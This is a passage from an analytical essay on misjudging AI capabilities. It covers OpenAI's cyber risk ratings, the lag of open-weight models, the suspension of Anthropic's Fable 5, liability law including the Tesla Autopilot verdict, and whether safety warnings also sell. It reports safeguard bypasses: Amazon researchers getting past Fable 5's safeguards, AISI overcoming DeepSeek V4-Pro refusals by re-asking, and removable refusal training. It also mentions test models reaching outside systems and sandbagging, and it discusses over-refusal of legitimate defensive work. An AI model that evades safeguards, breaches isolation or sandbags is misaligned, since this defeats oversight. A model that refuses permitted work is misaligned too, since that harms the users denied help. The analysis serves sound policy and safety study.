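| 7 August | Astra: "cannot rule out" Critical | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules, and monitored the rest. |
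| 1 September | Astra: Critical | It found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. | Only a small group of testers initially gets the advanced cyber functions. Monitors can stop a task. |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber: Critical | OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux. | Only vetted security customers get access. |

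The February evidence was thin. OpenAI says that passing all three sets of tests is necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. It had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because its results were not consistent enough, yet GPT-5.3-Codex raised the score on the consistency benchmark only from 87 to 90 percent. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts and could easily be chance. The improvement on simulated networks was larger, from 8 to 12 of 15 scenarios. But Irregular, an outside security firm, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the firm's most realistic multi-stage attacks.

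The February classification may therefore have been a false alarm. If so, it did little harm, since anyone who logged in got the capabilities by default. But the public could easily have missed the uncertainty. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", although the company had said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

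The September evidence was much stronger. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known browser flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It could not have memorised those two, and other people can check that the attacks work. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the 81 flaws found with GPT-6 Cyber as high severity.

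OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion, and delayed a large training run until 28 August. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, the company paused training of its most powerful models again in late September and resumed in October with stronger protections and no internet connection.

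OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in 2026 models under test also reached real outside systems. Testers decide how securely to isolate a model based on what they think it can do, so an estimate that is too low can also lead to inadequate isolation during testing.

### What early recognition is worth

The strongest cyber models have so far been closed, available only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it privately. AISI found that leading open-weight models trail the closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

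The lower figure comes from short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Four months after OpenAI first treated a model as High, people could therefore download one about as good at such tasks. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has few networks to test on.

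If the same lag applied to Astra, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. But AISI measured the lag against models that came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jump. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was well below the frontier. This was only three months after the jump, so the result is consistent with a lag of either seven months or two years. The Decoder reports that the testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to block offensive cyber work.

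The lag between closed and open models gives defenders a head start if they recognize early enough that they need one. Suppose the software in a country's hospitals contains 1,000 serious flaws that a new closed model could find, and that security engineers with access to the model fix 150 a month. The model's safeguards keep attackers from using it, so they must wait for an equally capable open model.

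| | Flaws left if the open model arrives after 4 months | Flaws left if it arrives after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers get access at once | 400 | 0 |
| Engineers get access two months late | 700 | 250 |
| Engineers never get access | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the developer misses the capability and releases the model without safeguards, attackers can exploit all 1,000 flaws from the first day. If it recognises the capability but denies the engineers access, it only postpones the same problem by a few months. Each month of delay uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the head start. The 25 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its firm conclusion would use up 12 to 20 percent of it.

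Real repairs would go less smoothly. Many hospitals install updates late, and attackers can study an update to learn which flaw it fixes. Finding flaws may also be cheap already. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a cost of $1.2 million for the search that covered 948 issues in Linux, or about $1,270 per issue. Attackers with an open model of the same quality might pay about the same.

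### Why open release makes a miss permanent

A developer that underestimates a closed model can correct the mistake by adding classifiers, banning accounts or withdrawing the model. These measures don't recover stolen data, but they stop attackers from using the model again.

With an open-weight model, the developer loses all these options on the day of release. People can copy the model, pass it on and run it where nobody can monitor them. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. AISI got past the occasional refusals of another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again.

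A developer can end a needless delay at any time by publishing the weights, but if it publishes a model whose cyber capability it failed to recognize, the danger lasts until defenders have fixed the vulnerabilities the model can find. In the earlier example of Larch, this difference meant that the company should wait for more tests if the probability that the model had the capability was about 0.25 percent, rather than 1 percent. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs stronger evidence that its model lacks the capability than one that keeps them, even if the two models are identical.

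Honest users benefit from the same permanence, because no company or government can suddenly take an open model away from them. They can also run it without sending private data to anyone.

### What restrictions cost defenders

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would still have a 36 percent chance of getting through at least once, though other monitors might catch the attacker. The company gives no comparable rate for legitimate requests, saying only that its safeguards may "occasionally" slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to security. It also admits that the safeguards will initially interfere more than it would like.

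According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is strongest for tasks that open models already do well, because a refusal then hinders the defender and hardly affects the attacker. It is weaker for skills that only Astra has, though defenders don't benefit from Astra's lead if they cannot use those skills.

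Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a disputed restriction. Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for use by trusted security partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

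The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how much dangerous capability this exposed. US officials said the National Security Agency thought the method could unlock abilities like those of Mythos, according to *Export Controls Force Anthropic to Disable Its Two Most Advanced AI Models*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order itself gave no details.

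Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Ma's *'It's not a jailbreak'* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read the Amazon research, calling the results "capabilities defenders need". Nobody disputed that the underlying model was dangerous. The suspension therefore depended on an estimate of how much of its dangerous capability an outsider could reach through Fable 5's safeguards.

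Anthropic had a commercial interest in the answer, but other researchers can repeat its comparison. If the comparison is right, the examples in the report gave attackers nothing new. The same method might still have produced something worse, since a few examples set only a lower bound. Anthropic's better evidence is that the company, two governments and outside firms had tried for thousands of hours to break the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. On the public record, the order looks like a false alarm, although officials may have had unpublished evidence.

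Anthropic said that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, all of whom lost access for more than two weeks. The damage to cyber defence was probably smaller. Security partners also lost Mythos 5, but the order did not cover older models, and Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. Anthropic also added a classifier that stayed in place after the suspension. It blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The classifier adds very little protection if weaker models can do the same work.

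Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that OpenAI also postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. According to Ma, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told his followers that developers might now be less willing to discuss weaknesses with the government. In that case, a false alarm about one model could lead officials to miss a danger in the next.

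Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for judging such bypasses. It would rate how much a method adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Scoring the first requires giving the same task to weaker models. Anthropic said on the day of the order that other public models could find the same flaws, so officials could probably have checked that claim before they acted.

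## How liability law divides the cost of a wrong estimate

Courts ask what developers, hospitals and drivers should have checked before they acted, but usually only after someone has been hurt. The victim bears the loss first, and liability law decides whether anyone else has to pay for it.

### Which precautions the law requires

Many of these claims rest on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with nobody aboard. Let *P* be the probability of harm, *L* the size of the loss and *B* the burden, or cost, of a precaution. Under the Hand formula, a person who skips the precaution is negligent when

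*B* < *P* × *L*

Strictly, only the harm the precaution would prevent should count. Suppose a pharmacist could check each of Larch's overnight answers for $5 and would catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones. If one answer in 10,000 would otherwise cause an injury, with an average loss of $500,000, the expected loss is $50 per answer and the check prevents $45 of it. The hospital is negligent if it doesn't pay the $5. If only one answer in a million would cause an injury, the check prevents 45 cents of harm, and the hospital can skip the check without being negligent.

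The same calculation applies to a dangerous capability. Suppose routine tests leave a 1 percent chance that Larch could help with a weapon, and a thorough search for that capability would cost its developer $2 million. If Larch has the capability, releasing it without safeguards carries a 2 percent chance of an attack that does $50 billion of harm. The expected loss is $10 million. If the search would find the capability nine times in ten, and safeguards would then prevent 80 percent of the harm, the search is worth $7.2 million before the cost of the safeguards, so the developer should pay for it. If the chance that Larch has the capability is only 0.1 percent, the search is worth $720,000 and the developer can skip it.

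Although the hospital overestimated Larch and the developer underestimated it, both put *P* too low in the formula. A court decides whether the harm was foreseeable by asking whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk, rather than simply accepting the defendant's own estimate. So a hospital that relied on an exam score can still lose if a month's trial on real questions would have shown how often Larch went wrong.

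A low probability of harm is not always an excuse. In 1966 the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Australia, held a ship's charterer liable for a fire that followed an oil spill in Sydney Harbour. The chance of a fire was very small, but a reasonable person would still have guarded against such serious harm.

Liability law seldom penalizes needless caution. If Larch refuses to answer a vaccine researcher's legitimate question, the researcher will rarely have a claim, because Larch's developer generally has no duty to answer her. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore make its model refuse too many requests.

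### Claims that a seller cannot support

A seller can face legal action for overstating what a product can do even if nobody can show an injury. DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The company said it could draft "ironclad" demand letters, write complaints for small claims court and challenge speeding tickets, according to *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising.

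The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The settlement, made final in February 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. It also bars DoNotPay from claiming to replace any professional service unless it has evidence. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

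The company needed evidence for its claims, so its failure to test counted against it. The FTC did not have to find a customer who had lost a case because of a bad letter. The weakness of this approach is that the FTC acted only after the company had been selling subscriptions for years.

State regulators bring such cases too. In August 2025, California's motor vehicles department was trying to withdraw Tesla's licence to sell cars, partly because it considered some product names misleading (Fortune, 2025). Tesla had avoided a halt to its California sales by February 2026, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

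Professionals must still check an AI tool's output even if the seller exaggerated what the tool can do. Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that an AI tool had made up, regardless of what the tool's maker had promised. A business is also responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. A German court ruled against a company whose chatbot had invented a doctor's credentials, reasoning that the chatbot was not a third party (*What Workday, OpenAI, and a German court have in common*, Gradient Flow newsletter).

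### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

An injured person can also sue on the grounds that the product's design was defective or its warnings were inadequate. *Benavides v. Tesla* involved both arguments and shows how a product's name and marketing can become evidence that people overestimated it.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator and was going 62 miles an hour when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

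Her family and Angulo first claimed that Tesla had carelessly misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed that claim before trial in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Florida law requires the person suing to have relied on the false statement, and the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said.

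The same statements still mattered to the claim about warnings. A manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that everyone knows a driver has to pay attention. Bloom replied that the test is what would be obvious to an average consumer, so it did not matter whether McGee had seen the marketing. Tesla had aired a commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had called cars with Autopilot safer than human drivers. In Tesla's survey, nearly 7 percent of respondents thought the name "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself.

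McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes if he made a mistake. He understood roughly what the system was for but overestimated how reliably it would compensate for his mistakes. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but neither braked nor sounded a warning.

Tesla's manual contained pages of clear warnings, which McGee had not read. That would normally defeat a claim about inadequate warnings, but Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla had made the manual too hard to find. She also ruled that the messages on the car's screen might not be adequate, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning the risk of injury or death.

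Tesla's marketing also supported the claim for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. Federal crash investigators had recommended that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. According to Tesla's manual, part of the system was only for highways and similar roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention, according to the company's records. After each lockout, he could switch it back on by parking and shifting back into drive. Bloom held that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life.

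In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla had to pay over $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. The post also notes that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. In most states, a driver found 67 percent responsible would get nothing from Tesla. The person who overestimates the product therefore usually bears the whole loss, and the manufacturer is more exposed to liability when the victim is a bystander.

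Tesla's supporters say the verdict will make cars less safe. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs said Autopilot should have switched off on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside the lane. The four groups reply that consumers did not expect those features, and that a car that brakes for objects beside the road would sometimes brake needlessly and be hit from behind.

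This is a good objection to the third feature, since braking for nothing is a harmful false alarm. It is weaker against the first, because the plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla already had the technology to restrict Autopilot by road, and Tesla itself had told drivers which roads were suitable. Causation is harder for the plaintiffs, because their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

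Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had argued that she should not have let the jury hear Musk's statements. The case is now before a federal appeals court, where the victims' side argued in September that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, though its sponsor could bring it back, according to Electrek.

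### When a developer misses a dangerous capability

McGee used Autopilot carelessly, but he meant no harm. A developer that underestimates a model is more likely to be sued over a crime someone committed with it. Victims could argue that the developer should have tested harder, added safeguards or warned people who could have protected themselves, such as the owners of vulnerable software.

The developer's first defence would be that the criminal caused the harm. Courts often accept this, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer that has published a threshold for help with cyberattacks could hardly call a cyberattack unforeseeable. It could still argue that its tests were reasonable and that the capability appeared only with tools nobody had thought of.

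To hold a developer liable for careless testing, a victim must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm. In 1886 Britain's House of Lords rejected a widow's claim against a railway after her husband's body was found on the line. No evidence showed how he had come to be hit, so even if the railway had been negligent, she could not prove that its negligence had killed him.

Victims of an AI-assisted attack could have the same trouble. Suppose a model multiplies attackers' chances of success by 1.42, the figure that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. Of every 142 successful attacks, 100 would have succeeded without the model, so the chance that any one of them depended on it is 42/142, or about 30 percent. In an ordinary civil case, a victim must show that this chance is more than 50 percent. If courts had only this statistic, all 142 victims would lose, and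 the developer would pay nothing for the 42 attacks its model had made possible. If the model multiplied success by 2.1, the chance would be 52 percent, and the developer could owe damages for every attack.

Chat records can show whether a model helped an attacker, for instance if the attacker asked how to get past an obstacle and then followed the answer. But a company has these records only if it runs the model itself. If the attacker downloaded an open-weight model, the developer has no record of the conversation, and the victim may not learn which model the attacker used.

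### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes several of these rules for defective products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December that year to put it into national law. The directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that under the directive's introductory text, AI developers should be treated as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

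A victim does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the manufacturer presented it, so advertising matters here too. Suppose a patient in Germany takes a wrong dose that a later version of Larch recommended. She still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But manufacturers usually know far more about a product than the people it injures, as Mondaq observes, and the directive reduces that advantage in three ways:

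- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as Larch's test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that Larch was defective.
- If Larch was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If the case is so technical that she would have excessive difficulty proving it, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

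The developer can try to rebut each presumption. It cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming a third party such as the hospital, or limit its liability to her by contract. It may owe less if she was at fault herself.

The developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The developer's own ignorance is irrelevant. A developer would probably lose the defence if, for example, it had never tried the kind of scaffolding that revealed GPT-4 Turbo's skill at exploiting software flaws, but other researchers already knew how to build it. The defence might succeed if a model was sandbagging and no known method could have exposed it.

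If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, the relevant knowledge includes what is discovered during that time. Being able to send the product updates counts as control. If researchers publish a better way to test Larch while its developer still controls it, the developer cannot rely on what was known a year earlier. Countries may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify it in the public interest.

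These rules will help victims of overestimated products more than victims of missed capabilities. Courts have yet to decide whether a model is defective because it did what a criminal asked, or whether, like a kitchen knife, it can be misused without being defective. In the example of the 142 attacks, a 30 percent chance that the model made the difference would hardly make the causal link "likely". Only individuals can claim damages, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. A patient whose treatment fails during a cyberattack might therefore recover damages, but the hospital could not recover the cost of rebuilding its network under the directive.

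### Losses larger than the company

A victim who can prove their whole case still gets nothing from a company with no money. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), explains that this weakens deterrence even before an accident, because a company cannot lose more than it owns and so has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets releases a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected payment is only $10 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion. Spending $50 million on testing that removes the danger would therefore prevent $100 million of expected harm but save the developer only $10 million in expected liability. If victims could prove causation only 30 percent of the time,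 the developer's expected payment without testing would fall to $3 million.

Shavell concluded that regulation before the harm works better than damages afterwards when losses could exceed a company's assets or when the company would probably escape a lawsuit. In favor of liability, he argued that a company often knows more than the regulator about its risks and what it would cost to reduce them, and that fear of damages makes it use that knowledge. All three conditions apply to AI developers, which is a case for using both regulation and liability. Liability can be the main safeguard against errors such as a wrong dose on a hospital ward, because most developers could easily pay the damages, but not against an epidemic, where the losses could exceed their assets.

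Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because an insurer would charge more for a poorly tested model. But insurers have few past losses from which to set a price, and they would cap their cover well below the cost of a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that when a model causes a small accident that could have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages for the disaster it risked. If an accident did $1 million of harm but came with a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the punitive damages would be $100 million, or 100 times the compensation. But the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more are constitutional, and the Chamber of Commerce considers even the five-to-one ratio in *Benavides* excessive.

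### Duties before any harm

Legislators have started to impose duties that apply whether or not a model hurts anyone.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main targets** | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above a set amount of training computation | Developers of the most computation-heavy models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Largely the same companies as in California |
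| **Testing** | They must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. | They must publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, and summarise the results when they release a model. | They must publish and follow a safety plan. |
| **Reporting** | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
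| **Maximum fine** | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Start** | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Only the European law directly orders developers to look for dangerous capabilities. California and New York mainly hold a developer to its own plan, so a developer with a vague plan faces less legal risk than one that sometimes fails to follow a demanding plan. That is a weakness, given how poorly Stelling and colleagues scored such documents. But regulators who don't yet know which tests work best could easily write the wrong ones into law, and outsiders can at least criticise a published plan.

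The American fines are also small. The developer that skipped the $2 million search for a dangerous capability would save twice California's largest fine for a single violation. It may care more about its reputation than about the fine.

Breaking a safety law can also make it easier for victims to sue. In many US courts, a defendant who violates a statute is automatically negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. An English court applied the same limit in 1874, after a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep off a ship whose owner had not provided the livestock pens required by law. The plaintiff lost because the pens were meant to stop disease. For the same reason, a patient who got a wrong dose probably couldn't use a law about catastrophic risk to prove negligence.

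### Whether it pays not to know

Some of the strongest evidence against Tesla came from its own files, including the survey about the name and the log of McGee's lockouts. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that a company with fewer records is safer in court. An earlier Florida case, *Tesla v. Banner*, supports that conclusion. An appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over Autopilot because the record did not show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that the system was likely to kill or seriously injure people. Bloom distinguished *Banner* partly because the plaintiffs before her had evidence of what Tesla knew.

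AI developers face the same problem whenever they test for dangerous capabilities. A report that says "we cannot rule out" a capability is useful to the public, but plaintiffs would also use it as their leading evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

Suppose a company could run a $300,000 test with a one in ten chance of revealing a flaw. Fixing the flaw would cost $20 million. If unfixed, it has a one in five chance of causing an accident that does $130 million of harm. As in *Benavides*, the jury would make the company pay a third of the $130 million, and another $200 million if it had known about the flaw.

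| What the company does | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $0.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Tests, and fixes any flaw it finds | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Tests, but leaves the flaw in place | $5.2 million | $2.9 million |

Testing and fixing is best overall, but the company does better by staying ignorant because it would bear only a third of the harm. If it had to pay the full $130 million, staying ignorant would cost it $2.6 million and it would run the test. Punitive damages alone don't create this problem, because a company that fixes what it finds never pays them.

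How much ignorance helps a company depends on the legal claim. It hurt DoNotPay because the company needed evidence before it advertised, and it is no defence under the European directive. In a negligence case, a court can find that a company should have tested, but the victim must then show what a test would have found, perhaps years after the developer has retired the model. Ignorance helps most against punitive damages, which in Florida require intentional misconduct or a conscious disregard for safety.

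One remedy is to treat a company that deliberately didn't test as if it knew what the test would have shown. In the example, not testing would then cost the company $4.9 million. Courts would have to distinguish a company that avoided a test from one that reasonably thought it unnecessary, and after an accident, some test that nobody ran will always look obvious. A small hospital might also give up a useful tool because it couldn't afford the studies a court might later expect.

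A second remedy is to keep test results out of court. US law already has a similar rule for repairs. A plaintiff generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. Protecting test results would make companies more willing to look for problems and write them down. It would also deprive people like the Benavides family of their best evidence, and a company could shield its most damaging documents by labeling them as tests. A narrower rule might protect a result only if the company promptly reported it to a regulator and acted on it.

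A third is a safe harbour, which would limit the liability of developers that test to an approved standard. That would reward testing, but elicitation methods improve so quickly that a developer could meet last year's standard and still miss what an attacker would find today. Letting the industry set the standard is riskier still. The Chamber of Commerce argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages against companies whose products comply with industry standards. That rule would protect every developer from punitive damages even if all of them tested too little. Hand rejected a similar argument in 1932, in a case about two tugs without radios that missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios to receive such warnings, but he held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

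Legislators can also require the tests, as the EU does, so that a developer can't choose to stay ignorant. But the developer still decides how thoroughly to test, and it has the same reasons as before to hope that it finds nothing. A regulator would have to ask for positive controls or send in outside testers whose fees don't depend on the developer's goodwill.

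## Whether caution should run in opposite directions

A developer that hopes its safety tests find nothing wants a low estimate of what its model can do, while its sales staff want a high one. One proposal is to assume the less convenient figure. This means assuming the lowest capability that is plausible given the evidence when people's safety depends on the system working, and the highest when the capability itself could endanger them.

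Caution can run in opposite directions without contradiction. Suppose a faulty machine has produced tablets that contain between 90 and 110 milligrams of a drug. A pharmacist should assume 90 milligrams when checking whether a tablet is strong enough to cure a patient, and 110 when checking whether it could poison her. Both assumptions come from the same belief about what the tablets contain.

The same goes for the bounds of 0.7 and 12.1 percent on Larch's success rate, which come from 2 successes in 50 attempts at a laboratory procedure. Someone would contradict herself only by telling a laboratory as fact that Larch can't do the procedure and then telling a regulator that it can.

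The proposal assumes that wrongly relying on a useful system does more harm than wrongly declining to use it. That is often true, but not always. If Sweden's screening programme had rejected AI support out of caution, it would have missed cancers that it found with AI.

### Whether warnings also sell

Sellers' incentives are another reason for the proposal, besides the consequences of errors. A seller earns more if customers overestimate its product's reliability, and spends less on safeguards if regulators underestimate the product's danger. Sellers are therefore likely to overstate reliability to customers and understate danger to regulators, and both errors could hurt people.

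There is good evidence for the first half of this argument, including the "hallucination-free" legal citations and the robot lawyer whose work nobody had compared with a human lawyer's. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI have several times treated a model as dangerous, and accepted restrictions on its use, before they were sure that it was. But outsiders know much less about the models that developers cleared, so the public record may make developers look more cautious than they are.

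Critics argue that a high estimate of danger can be profitable too. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of human extinction also advertise the technology's power. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts see political and financial benefits in the warnings for the two companies, which want to shape their industry's rules and need investors before they list their shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the warnings distract from present dangers such as military AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

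The blogger Scott Alexander rejects the critics' explanation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. He also points out that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

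This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but a sincere warning can still help sell a product. The closest thing to a test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read about AI. One group of 97 read articles about its dangers, including a claim that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons in power, and their views of AI shifted substantially in a single session. The researchers asked about topics such as loss of human control and safety testing, but not about what people would buy or invest in. A better test would show business customers the same result, described to some as an achievement and to others as a danger, and compare how much the two groups would pay.

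Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has responded to the opposite complaint, that warnings put people off. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he says leaders' warnings are not the main reason the public distrusts AI, and that he doubts a positive marketing campaign would help. Some people had urged Anthropic to run one, so they at least did not think frightening people was good for business, though investors may react differently from the public.

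If warnings do help sell AI, customers who buy because of them are making a mistake. The supposed pitch, as Alexander describes it, is that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for your business. But a hazard warning is about the most a system can do, so it is poor evidence of how reliably the system will do ordinary work. A model is dangerous if it can find one serious software flaw in several hundred attempts, but a business would not keep an employee who succeeded that rarely.

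The critics' claim also affects how much weight a safety team should give a warning. If a company would have issued the same warning about a harmless model, the warning is no evidence that the model is dangerous. The team can learn more from a company's decision to restrict a model it could have sold than from a general essay about future AI, because the restriction loses the company revenue and the essay costs it little. The team can learn even more from test results that outsiders can repeat.

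### Bowman's argument against understating AI

People who worry about harmful uses of AI can be tempted to describe a system as weaker than it is so that nobody will use it. Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that this backfires. He was writing for other researchers in natural language processing, the field that develops language models, because he thought they often understated what their best systems could do.

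Some papers understated what current systems could do by citing old results. In 2017, two researchers showed that altering passages in a reading test fooled the best question-answering programs but not people. The best program they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on one of the altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that version, but later papers cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from 2021 that analysed language models and found that none examined a model released after the summer of 2019.

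Other researchers misread the results of tests made only of questions that a particular model had got wrong. That model necessarily scores zero on such a test, however capable it is. Bowman notes that because careful people disagree about some answers, someone could build a test on which a competent human would also score zero.

A third kind of understatement came from papers that cited a philosophical argument as if it predicted how well models would perform. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" refers to the relation between language and the world outside it. But on that definition, a model could translate perfectly without any access to meaning, so the argument doesn't predict performance.

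Bowman gives two main reasons why such claims do harm, one of which concerns the people who operate AI systems. A system can be useful to its operator and harmful to someone else, as Larch was when it improved the hospital's shortlist but ranked older applicants no better than chance. Suppose a critic tells the recruiters that Larch can't understand a résumé. They have seen it find good candidates, so they stop believing her. When she then tells them about the older applicants, they ignore her, although she is right.

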